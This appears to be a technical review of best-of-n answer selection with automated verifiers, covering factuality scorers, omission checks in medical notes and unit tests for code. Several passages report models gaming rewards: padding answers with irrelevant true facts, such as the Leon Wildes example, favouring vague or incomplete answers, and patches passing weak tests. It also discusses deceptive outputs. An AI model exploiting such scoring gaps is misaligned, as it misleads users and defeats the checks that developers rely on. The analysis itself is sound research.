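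Hou's reversals were also random, so they affected every kind of wrong answer equally. Such errors pull every feature back towards its original share. In the framing example, reversing 10% of a perfect verifier's verdicts would leave framing at 22%, and reversing half would leave it at the generator's 30%. Real errors tend to concentrate on particular answers. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If those answers share a feature, each judge favours it, and a majority vote would not remove that bias.

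### More samples bring in harder questions

The share formula holds for one question at a time. Across many questions, the mix of returned answers can change with n, because larger batches produce passing answers to questions where smaller batches usually produce none. Those questions tend to be hard for the generator, and on hard questions a larger share of the passing answers is wrong.

If the verifier passes every correct answer, the share of passing answers that are wrong is

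(1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the chance that a candidate is correct and f is the false-accept rate. With a false-accept rate of 5%, about 5% of passing answers are wrong when the generator is right half the time. When it is right one time in twenty, about 49% are wrong. Sampling more answers to the same question changes neither figure.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect with mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and the verifier compared only the final result with a reference answer. The researchers put a problem in the first group if one of its first two answers passed and the other failed, in the second if the first passing answer came on the third or fourth attempt, and in the third if it came on the fifth to eighth. Three mathematicians with PhDs then assessed 100 passing answers from each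 group without knowing which group each came from.

They judged that 28% of the passing answers in the first group should not have passed, compared with 35% in the second and 49% in the third. With 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% probably isn't. When two language models judged 1,000 answers per group, the rates were lower but followed the same trend, rising from 11.8% to 24.4% with one model and from 6.7% to 12.6% with the other.

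The mathematicians also failed answers that were right but had unsound reasoning, so these figures are not rates of wrong final answers. A check of the final result does not score the argument, so a user who relies on the explanation may come away with a false belief about why the answer is right. In an example from Rao and colleagues, several attempts reached the required decimal through irrelevant steps or gibberish.

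In a second test, the error was in the reference answer. While collecting training data with another model, Rao and colleagues replaced the correct result with "0" for 20% of problems. The search found an answer matching the false reference in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1% with sixteen. More attempts give a rare answer more chances to appear, and a verifier with the wrong reference then accepts it.

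The same change in the mix of questions can make framing more common even if the verifier treats framed and plain answers alike. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions. On easy questions, 90% of candidates pass, and 10% of the passing answers are framed. On hard questions, 5% pass, and half of those are framed. With one candidate per question, 12% of the answers that users receive are framed, since the system rarely answers a hard question. With 50 candidates, it answers 92% of the hard questions, and the framed share rises to 29%. A developer who looked only at this overall share could wrongly conclude that selecting from more candidates favours framed answers, even though the share for each kind of question has not changed.

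### Graded scores

With a graded score, a larger batch pushes the top candidate further up the scale. *Whether or Where?* (2026) expresses the average quality of the returned answer in terms of score ranks, and the same approach works for any feature. Let u be the rank of an answer among everything the generator might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let φ(u) be the share of answers at that rank that have feature F. Then

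share of F after selection = ∫₀¹ φ(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is how many times as often selection returns an answer at rank u as the generator writes one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the same factor for answers spread evenly between 0 and 1 whose score rises with their position. With one candidate, the factor is 1 at every rank, so selection changes nothing. With ten, the returned answer is on average at the 91st percentile, and with a hundred, at the 99th. As n grows, the share of returned answers with F moves towards the share among the very highest-scoring answers.

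The factor never exceeds n, so the share of F never exceeds n × P(F). This also follows more simply because the system can't return an answer with F unless at least one candidate has it, and n candidates contain an average of n × P(F) such answers. The limit is informative for rare features. If one answer in a thousand contains a certain misleading claim, best-of-16 selection returns an answer with that claim at most 1.6% of the time, however high those answers score. For framing that starts at 30%, the limit passes 100% at four candidates, so it doesn't constrain the share.

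A feature's frequency after selection can come close to the limit. Suppose 1% of answers have feature F, and they are exactly the 1% with the highest scores. Selection then returns an answer with F whenever the batch contains one, which happens 9.6% of the time with ten candidates and 63% of the time with a hundred. A pass/fail verifier that accepts half of all candidates could not raise F's frequency above 2%.

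The share need not rise or fall steadily. In the next example, framing appears in 20% of answers in the lower half of the score range, 60% of those between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and none of the top tenth.

| Number of candidates | Share of returned answers with framing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.3% |

A developer who compared one candidate with four would conclude that the score favours framing, but comparing one with fifty would lead to the opposite conclusion. Both comparisons would be accurate for the batch sizes tested. According to *Whether or Where?*, adding one more candidate to a batch of n matters mainly around the rank 1 − 1/n. For a system that samples ten candidates, the answers to inspect for framing are therefore those around the 90th percentile and above.

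*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two kinds of score behave differently as n grows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far the returned answers have moved from the generator's own output. Researchers had commonly taken it to equal log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows without limit, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. In their example, a model produces two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 for a thousand samples. The divergence levels off because, once almost every batch contains an output that scores 1, drawing more samples barely changes which output is returned.

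Many correctness scores fall between these cases. Factual precision, for example, acts as a graded score in a small batch, but as a pass/fail check once the batch is large enough to contain several answers that score 100%. If ties are broken at random, the share of selected answers with a given feature then settles at the share among answers that score 100%.

### Misleading output without a motive

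Selection can return a misleading answer even if nothing in the system favours misleading anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether the program says it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output is a statement that the program will make the trade and hide it from the user. The second coin is independent of the first, and concealment plays no part in the choice, even though the output looks like a plan to deceive. Biased coins could make this output more common without adding a motive.

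A random pick among passing answers works the same way. If a fifth of passing answers are misleading truths, a fifth of users receive one, even though the tie-break ignores their effect on the reader. The generator may still write misleading answers because of a prompt to promote a product or training that rewarded pleasing users. But when the system returns a misleading answer, that is not evidence that the verifier favours such answers, or even that the generator usually writes them. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for the related error of treating a sampled output as evidence of the model's preference when chance produced it and the model's own scores favoured a truthful one.

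A misleading answer has the same effect on a person who believes it whether or not there was a motive to mislead, but the remedy differs. If the verifier passes true but misleading answers as often as candid ones, a more accurate check for false statements won't change the balance between them. The developer would have to change what the generator writes or add a check for what the answer leaves out. If misleading answers pass more often, the verifier is part of the cause.

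Shkolnikov's test for a deceptive preference suggests a way to tell the two situations apart. In a simulated stock-trading task, he compares denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, with admitting to one that did not, which protects nothing. Both reports are false. A model that favours only the first is responding to the advantage of misleading someone, while a model that favours both may just be inaccurate. A developer could test a verifier similarly by writing each true answer in two versions, one plain and one framed, that state the same facts. If the verifier passes both versions equally often, selection doesn't reward the framing itself, even if framed answers become more common among the answers users receive.

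## Selecting by factual accuracy

A fact-checking pipeline usually scores a prose answer by its factual precision. Missing facts don't lower this score, and a vague claim counts as much as an exact one. Selecting answers by factual precision can therefore favour brief or vague answers over candid ones.

### From an answer to a score

The best-known pipelines are FActScore (2023) and its successors SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024). All three use a language model to judge each claim against evidence from a search (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ICML 2026).

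The pipelines differ mainly in where they search and which claims they count. FActScore searches Wikipedia. In the version that *IUQ* (2026) describes, software splits the Wikipedia article on the topic into passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each claim. GPT-4o then labels the claim correct or incorrect. SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search, which covers more topics. VeriScore counts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so opinions and advice don't affect the score.

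In symbols, an answer with T claims, S of them supported, has a factual precision of P = S / T.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared VeriScore with two human annotators and found that its acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The results also depended on the evidence used. When the researchers rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's own Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. A selector could likewise choose a different candidate if the evidence source changed.

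Checking also takes time and many searches. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu found that VeriScore took almost four minutes and about 33 searches per answer when its steps ran one after another, and about 11 seconds when they ran in parallel. Choosing among ten candidates would take roughly 330 searches per question.

### Why precision favours saying less

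If each claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a three-claim answer is entirely true 86% of the time (0.95³) and a twelve-claim answer 54% of the time (0.95¹²). When half the candidates are short (three claims) and half are long (twelve claims), and the system picks at random among those with no false claim, 61% of the returned answers are short. As with any pass/fail score, this share does not depend on the number of candidates. If the system instead ranks candidates by factual precision, the short share is about 56% with two candidates and approaches 61% in large batches, because these nearly always contain several answers that score 100%.

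The effect grows as claims become less reliable. If each claim is true with probability 0.8, short answers make up 88% of those that pass an all-true filter. But real errors are not independent, as Li and colleagues note that one false statement early in an answer can lead to others. This clustering weakens the effect, because a long answer then has fewer separate chances to go wrong.

In these examples the short answers win because they contain fewer errors, which is what a correctness score ought to reward. But a verifier that wrongly rejects some true claims also penalises length among answers that contain no errors. Suppose a pipeline rejects 10% of all claims and, as with VeriScore, 35% of its rejections and 3% of its acceptances are mistakes. It then rejects about 4% of true claims. If these mistakes are independent, a wholly true answer passes 89% of the time if it has three claims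 and 62% of the time if it has twelve. If the short answer omits a drug's side effects and the long one includes them, selection raises the odds of returning the short one by about 40%, so the verifier unintentionally rewards selective disclosure.

Answers with no checkable claims need a special rule, because S/T has no value when T is zero. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives them a precision of zero. Excluding them raised the score of one training method, FAITH, from 0.101 to 0.781 on a set of fact-seeking requests, which implies that about 87% of its answers contained no checkable claim. A selector that scored such answers zero would rank an honest "I don't know" level with an answer in which every claim is false, while one that treated them as free of errors would always pass vague answers such as "It may help some people".

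### Training on the most precise drafts

Chen and colleagues came close to testing best-of-n selection by factual precision. They generated ten drafts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of about 3,000 prompts, kept the draft with the highest precision according to VeriScore, and fine-tuned the model on those drafts.

Across six sets of factual questions, the model's precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell by a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5. Many unsupported claims disappeared too. GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's 51% of the time, so the loss of detail did not make the answers look worse overall.

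Selection may not explain all of this training result, because the model also learned from the drafts to reason at length before answering. Fine-tuning a second model on randomly chosen drafts would separate the two effects. Still, Chen and colleagues observe that more factual drafts tend to be shorter, because they lack false statements. When they later trained the model on pairs of drafts that differed in precision, they accepted only pairs of nearly equal length. The number of supported claims per answer then recovered to 25.7, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 37.8% of the time.

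In separate runs, they used reinforcement learning with a reward made of up to three terms:

R = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to T to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. In the third, which Chen and colleagues call the relevance term, B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

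| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten drafts | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then pairs of similar length | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
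| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The precision-only reward did not cut detail, even though making fewer claims can raise precision. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, since an answer with three claims, all true, scores 0.75, while one with twelve scores 0.92. But the win rate fell to 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that some of the facts had become less relevant. Adding the detail reward improved both precision and detail, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

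In an extreme case from an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details about his work were "not readily available". It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. When detail was weighted more heavily, the irrelevant facts returned. The term uses a language model to judge which answer is better overall, so the improved reward no longer measures only correctness.

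Padding can also inflate the measured accuracy of a finished model. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* excluded irrelevant claims, the precision of the methods that produce long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the more varied requests. Selecting drafts by a score that combines precision with detail is likely to favour padded ones too.

### Scoring what an answer covers

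VeriScore includes a partial remedy for brevity. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out, it combines precision with a form of recall:

R = min(S / K, 1), and F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the number of correct claims that a good answer to this type of question should contain. With K = 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F₁ of 0.40. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F₁ of 0.89. Selecting by F₁ instead of precision therefore favors the longer answer, despite its five unsupported claims.

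This recall counts facts without checking which ones they are, so twenty true claims about immigration law would get full recall on a question about Leon Wildes. Chen and colleagues also object to K, which in practice is the median number of claims the pipeline extracts from answers in the dataset. They call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

A checklist of specific facts comes closer to measuring completeness. Li and colleagues built one for each training question by collecting claims from a model's answers, keeping those that Wikipedia supported, and dropping duplicates and unimportant ones. During training, a language model marked each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. The recall reward was the share of items marked consistent. A separate truthfulness reward was the average estimated probability that each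 claim in the answer was true.

When the truthfulness reward was the only factual reward, precision on a set of Wikipedia-based questions rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, measured with K = 32, fell from 66% to 37%. On two other sets of questions, the model's answers won only 37% and 15% of comparisons. When the checklist reward was used instead, recall rose from 66% to 68%, but precision fell from 43.5% to 42.4%. Giving the two rewards equal weight kept recall at 68% and raised precision to 55.2%. The model's answers then won 95% and 66% of comparisons on the other two sets, although all these runs also included a small reward for answers that people tend to prefer.

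The checklist contains only facts that the model wrote in an earlier answer. If that answer left out a drug's bleeding risk, for example, later answers would not lose marks for leaving it out too.

Facts also differ in importance, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a recall measure that takes this into account. In the drug example, a simple count would treat the bleeding risk and the year the drug went on sale as equal. An importance-weighted measure would penalise an answer far more for omitting the bleeding risk than for omitting the year. Someone still has to decide which facts are important, and that decision influences which true answers are selected.

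### True events in a false order

Splitting an answer into claims can lose information about how the claims relate to each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test this. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A reordered version puts the outing with John before the violence, so Amy seems to have provoked it.

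The benchmark starts from 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and an algorithm shuffled them. For n events, the degree of shuffling is

D = (number of pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

The researchers made four versions of each summary, from heavily shuffled (D between 0.80 and 0.90) to barely shuffled (0.05 to 0.15). GPT-4o-mini then wrote each version one event at a time, having been told that every new event happened after the earlier ones. People checked 200 of these texts and found that, at each level of shuffling, 98% to 100% kept the core events intact and 96% to 100% changed the overall meaning.

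Zheng and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that an accurate summary scores higher than a reordered one, with ties counting half. FActScore achieved 50.5%, where 50% is chance. GPT-4o-mini, scoring the whole text at once, reached 64.2%, the best result among the existing methods. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and a current model reading the whole text might do much better. A stronger model would not help FActScore much, because the claims it checks no longer preserve the order.

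These texts are debatable examples of misleading truths. If a text places the violence "after" the outing, it makes a false claim about time that the pipeline has failed to extract. If it describes the outing and then the violence without saying when each happened, every sentence is true, and readers form the false belief because they normally assume that a story follows the order of events. MontageLie contains both kinds of text. It also includes accurate summaries retold with flashbacks and counts these as correct, so it penalises a false sequence of events but not an unusual order of telling.

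A pipeline can treat order as something to check. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose, separates events from descriptions and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the answer with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × (1 − D) + (1 − α) × F.

Here E is the share of events that are correct, F is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events. Suppose an answer has five events and five descriptions, all correct, but three of the ten pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its factual precision is 100%, but its DoveScore is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5, or 85%. A selector using DoveScore would pick a version with the events in the right order over this one.

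In the tests, DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.3%, well above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. DoveScore also addresses only the order of events. When the models in *JANUS* put a product's attractions before its drawbacks, the order implied nothing about time, so a chronology check would not detect the slant.

### Missing facts

The closest test of how verifiers treat omissions comes from medicine, where AI scribes write notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice when such a note is incomplete. They work at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, and one of the remedies they recommend is their own design. They released the prompts, the test notes and the judgements on them.

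The main test used 495 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, judged against a list of facts from the transcript. The other lacked a fact in 293 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the remaining 202. A language model scored each note after reading it with the transcript, and the researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half. That rate equals the chance that a system picking the higher-scoring of two notes, and breaking ties at random, would return the better one.

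Eight simple designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where 0.50 is chance. The table shows two of these designs and two of the remedies.

| Verifier | Added or altered statement | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only that the transcript supports the note, yes or no | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scores support and completeness, eight runs combined | 0.94 | 0.63 |
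| Lists the facts, then checks each one separately | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Lists and checks the facts within one prompt, with extended reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The verifier that checked only for support neither rewarded nor penalised omissions. Telling the model to look for omissions too helped only a little. Fox and colleagues suggest this is because an omission leaves the model no text to examine. In their main remedy, a language model lists the important facts in the transcript before it sees the note, then checks separately whether each fact is in the note.

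The researchers measured what each part of the remedy contributed on a smaller set of 131 omissions. A plain judge scored 0.57. Giving it the list of facts raised the score to 0.63, and also asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Checking for missing facts doesn't replace checking for false ones. The fact-by-fact score dropped to 0.66 on added or altered statements, because an invented finding does not reduce the number of real findings in the note. Complete notes also covered only slightly more of the listed facts than incomplete notes, averaging 95.3% against 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. In a real batch, other differences between candidates could easily outweigh a gap that small. On the smaller set, a rule that flagged a note if any critical fact was missing caught 2.7 times as many omissions as a threshold on the average,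 with the same number of false alarms.

Even with these remedies, the verifier missed most omissions. When it judged one note at a time, the critical-fact rule flagged 24.6% of incomplete notes and 2.7% of complete ones, while the single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The critical-fact rule caught none of the 57 omissions where the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. On notes from real commercial scribes, both methods raised many more false alarms, flagging 22% and 44% of notes in which an earlier review had found no fault.

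That earlier review also shows how much the results depend on the definition of an important omission. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team had language models confirm or reject possible errors in 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of errors confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In the omission study, two models that graded the importance of the same details hardly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18). With a written grading guide, two models from different companies reached 0.66. To select for completeness, a developer therefore needs a written standard as well as a capable model.

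The task is also easier here than it would be for most assistants, because the transcript contains every fact that the note should cover. A user who asks whether a drug is worth taking provides no such document. The list of facts then has to come from a search, the model's own knowledge or the other candidates, and it will miss whatever those sources miss.

### Vague claims and "I don't know"

Making an answer less exact can also raise its precision. "The drug lowers the risk of stroke" is easier to support than "The drug lowers yearly stroke risk from 2 to 1 in 10,000", and each counts as one supported claim. If the generator sometimes gets figures wrong, selecting by precision will favour candidates without figures. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites earlier work that guarantees a high probability of correctness by deliberately making a model's output progressively less specific.

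Another way to avoid errors is to decline to answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 10, the threshold is 91%.

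On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer 34% of the time. Of the answers it did give, 95.8% were correct, up from 88.6%. Too large a penalty removed useful answers too, and a model trained with λ = 20 declined every question on a set of logic puzzles. Only describing the penalty in a prompt had little effect on the 11 leading models tested, which typically declined less than 1% of the time.

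These problems have a single final answer, so a model can either give it or openly decline. A prose answer can also drop one claim and keep the rest. Suppose a system applies the same reward to each claim about the drug, with λ = 10, and is 95% sure of the benefit but only 85% sure of the bleeding rate. Only the benefit clears the 91% threshold, so the best-scoring answer states the benefit and omits the bleeding rate. Adding "I don't know how often it causes serious bleeding" would leave the score unchanged, because leaving out a claim and admitting ignorance both earn zero, but only with the admission would the reader know that something is missing. A developer could break this tie by giving a small reward for stating which important facts remain uncertain.

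### How readers react

At IBM Research, Do and Geyer found no clear sign that users notice and dislike gaps in answers. They showed 148 IBM employees biographies by ChatGPT in which human annotators had judged an average of 43% of the claims false. One group saw the original text, a second saw it with the false claims highlighted, and a third saw it with the true claims highlighted. For a fourth group, the researchers replaced the false claims with "[..]". For a fifth, they made the false claims vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

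| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Original | False claims removed | False claims made vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 3.22 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Correctness of the answer | 3.15 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Completeness of the answer | 3.45 | 3.07 | 3.43 |

Removing the false claims or making them vague significantly raised both trust and perceived correctness. The differences in perceived completeness were not statistically significant, even though the "[..]" marks showed readers where text was missing. Readers opened the linked Wikipedia article at similar rates in all three groups, between 56% and 59%.

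The extra trust was justified in this experiment because the researchers removed only claims that human annotators had marked as false. An automatic pipeline would also remove some true claims, and best-of-n selection doesn't show readers where a rejected candidate said more. The participants knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, and Do and Geyer suggest that readers who knew of an important missing fact might have rated the answers lower. Someone asking an assistant about an unfamiliar drug is in the same position, and their rating may not reveal that the answer left out the side effects. A developer would therefore need to test what the person came to believe about the drug.

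The experiment had only 27 to 33 people in each group, so it could also have missed a real drop in perceived completeness. The shortened biographies averaged 0.38 points below the originals, while the vague versions scored almost the same as the originals. If that pattern held in a larger study, vagueness would be harder for readers to notice than shortening.

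## Selecting by unit tests

Vagueness can raise the factual precision of a prose answer, but it doesn't help a program pass unit tests, because approximate output usually fails. However, a test suite covers only the inputs that someone chose. It doesn't measure how easily another programmer could maintain the code, and it doesn't cover the assistant's summary of its work, which may be the only part the user reads.

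### Choosing among programs

For code, best-of-n selection usually works by elimination. The system discards every program that fails a test and picks one of the rest.

In an invented example, a user asks for a function that recognises leap years. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a century year must also be divisible by 400. The test suite covers 2023, 2024 and 2000.

| Program's rule for a leap year | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | Three tests | 1900 |
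|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divisible by 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Pass | Yes (wrong) |
| B: divisible by 4 but not by 100 | No | Yes | No (wrong) | Fail | No |
| C: the full rule | No | Yes | Yes | Pass | No |

A and C both pass all three tests, so a random tie-break returns the wrong program half the time. The tests are correct, but none uses an input on which A and C differ. Adding a test for 1900 would leave only C.

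*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* describes an incorrect solution to a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list. The solution converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

### Wrong programs that pass

Stroebl and colleagues used this kind of error to show that false accepts cap the accuracy of resampling, as the success formula implies. Their verifiers were the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They used the more thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which passing programs were correct.

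Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The researchers also calculated how many samples to draw if a correct program earns one point and a wrong one that passes loses several. When the loss was four points, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for drawing more.

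Iyengar repeated the analysis in 2026 but measured the false-accept rate instead, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval+, this rate rose with the generator's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.97 across 17 models. The rate also rose with accuracy on MBPP+ and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a weak generator is right 10% of the time with a false-accept rate of 1.5%, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with a false-accept rate of 31%. About 12% of the weak generator's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong one's, because the strong generator makes far fewer mistakes. Its mistakes are probably closer to correct code and harder for a fixed test suite to catch.

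Iyengar traces the effect to the pass mark for verifiers that give a graded score. With a fixed mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong mathematics answers more often when they came from the larger of two Llama models. When Iyengar reset the mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. Pass/fail tests have no mark to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator has to measure the suite's false-accept rate again and may need new tests.

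Correct programs may also be easier to read. Stroebl and colleagues asked for particular naming conventions, comments and length limits, and found that correct programs followed these instructions more often than incorrect programs that passed the tests. A more thorough test suite would therefore tend to select more readable code.

Larger programs show similar gaps. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent has to write patches (changes to the code) that resolve 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the issues and rechecked 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. One issue required code that converts a database password to text. The original test tried only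 a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Failing a stronger test does not prove that a patch is wrong. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 issues because the tests were tied to details of the reference solution. They also describe PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark. Running all the developers' tests rejected 68 of them, while comparing each patch with the reference solution on generated inputs flagged 260. People who inspected 77 of the flagged patches judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. More computation would not settle such cases, because someone first has to decide what the program should do.

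### Tests that models write

People who ask an assistant for a program seldom supply tests, so a model often has to write them. If the model misunderstands the request, its tests may contain the same mistake as its program. In an experiment described by Wu and colleagues, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed model-written tests, but 50 of them failed tests that the researchers had withheld. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. After the patches were revised using the model-written tests, 22 more from each model passed those tests, but the number that also passed the withheld tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o.

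Model-written tests also reject a lot of correct code. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the benchmarks' official tests had already labelled correct or incorrect. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.12% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.47% of correct ones. The best agent's tests reproduced the bug and sorted every patch correctly on only 9.21% of issues.

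Which test suite selects better depends on the number of candidates. Suppose half of the candidates are correct and these average rates apply to every issue. With four candidates, the success formula gives a 63% chance of returning a correct patch with the GPT-5.6-sol tests and 70% with the Opus 4.8 tests, which are less likely to reject every candidate. The stricter GPT-5.6-sol tests do better from seven candidates onward. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of success approaches 81% with the GPT-5.6-sol tests and 75% with the Opus 4.8 tests. Real rates vary widely between issues, so the crossover point is only illustrative.

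A test can also favour one acceptable design over another. For an issue about server addresses, GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that required an error when a setting was empty, although the issue did not ask for one. The test rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. Human-written tests can have the same fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that developers often write tests to check one specific change, which makes them too strict for other valid solutions. Selecting by such tests favours responses that resemble the test writer's solution, even if a different one would suit the user better.

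Another approach avoids writing expected outputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs behave differently. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of 1 for such an input, 0 for a valid input that doesn't distinguish the programs, and −1 for an invalid input.

To select a program, the system gives the trained model random pairs of candidates and collects 512 inputs. For each input, it runs every candidate, groups the candidates that produce the same output, and gives one vote to each candidate in the largest group. It selects the candidate with the most votes. The table shows the share of problems solved when Qwen3-30B wrote 64 programs per problem.

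| Benchmark | One program at random | Vote on random inputs | Vote on inputs from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

The chosen inputs helped on all five benchmarks, but on OJBench they helped barely more than random inputs. They also exposed an error that one benchmark's tests had missed. Two programs that passed all of those tests returned 159 and 167 on a new input, because the second program did not follow a rule about which numbers it could remove.

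Voting, however, treats the most common output as correct. If most candidates treated every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, voting would pick the wrong output for 1900. When a problem has a single right output and candidates produce different outputs for the same input, at least one candidate is wrong, but identifying which requires other evidence.

### Code that passes but needs more work

A program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who will maintain it. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project's code) covering 95 issues. Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

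Reviewers differ in strictness, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, or 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

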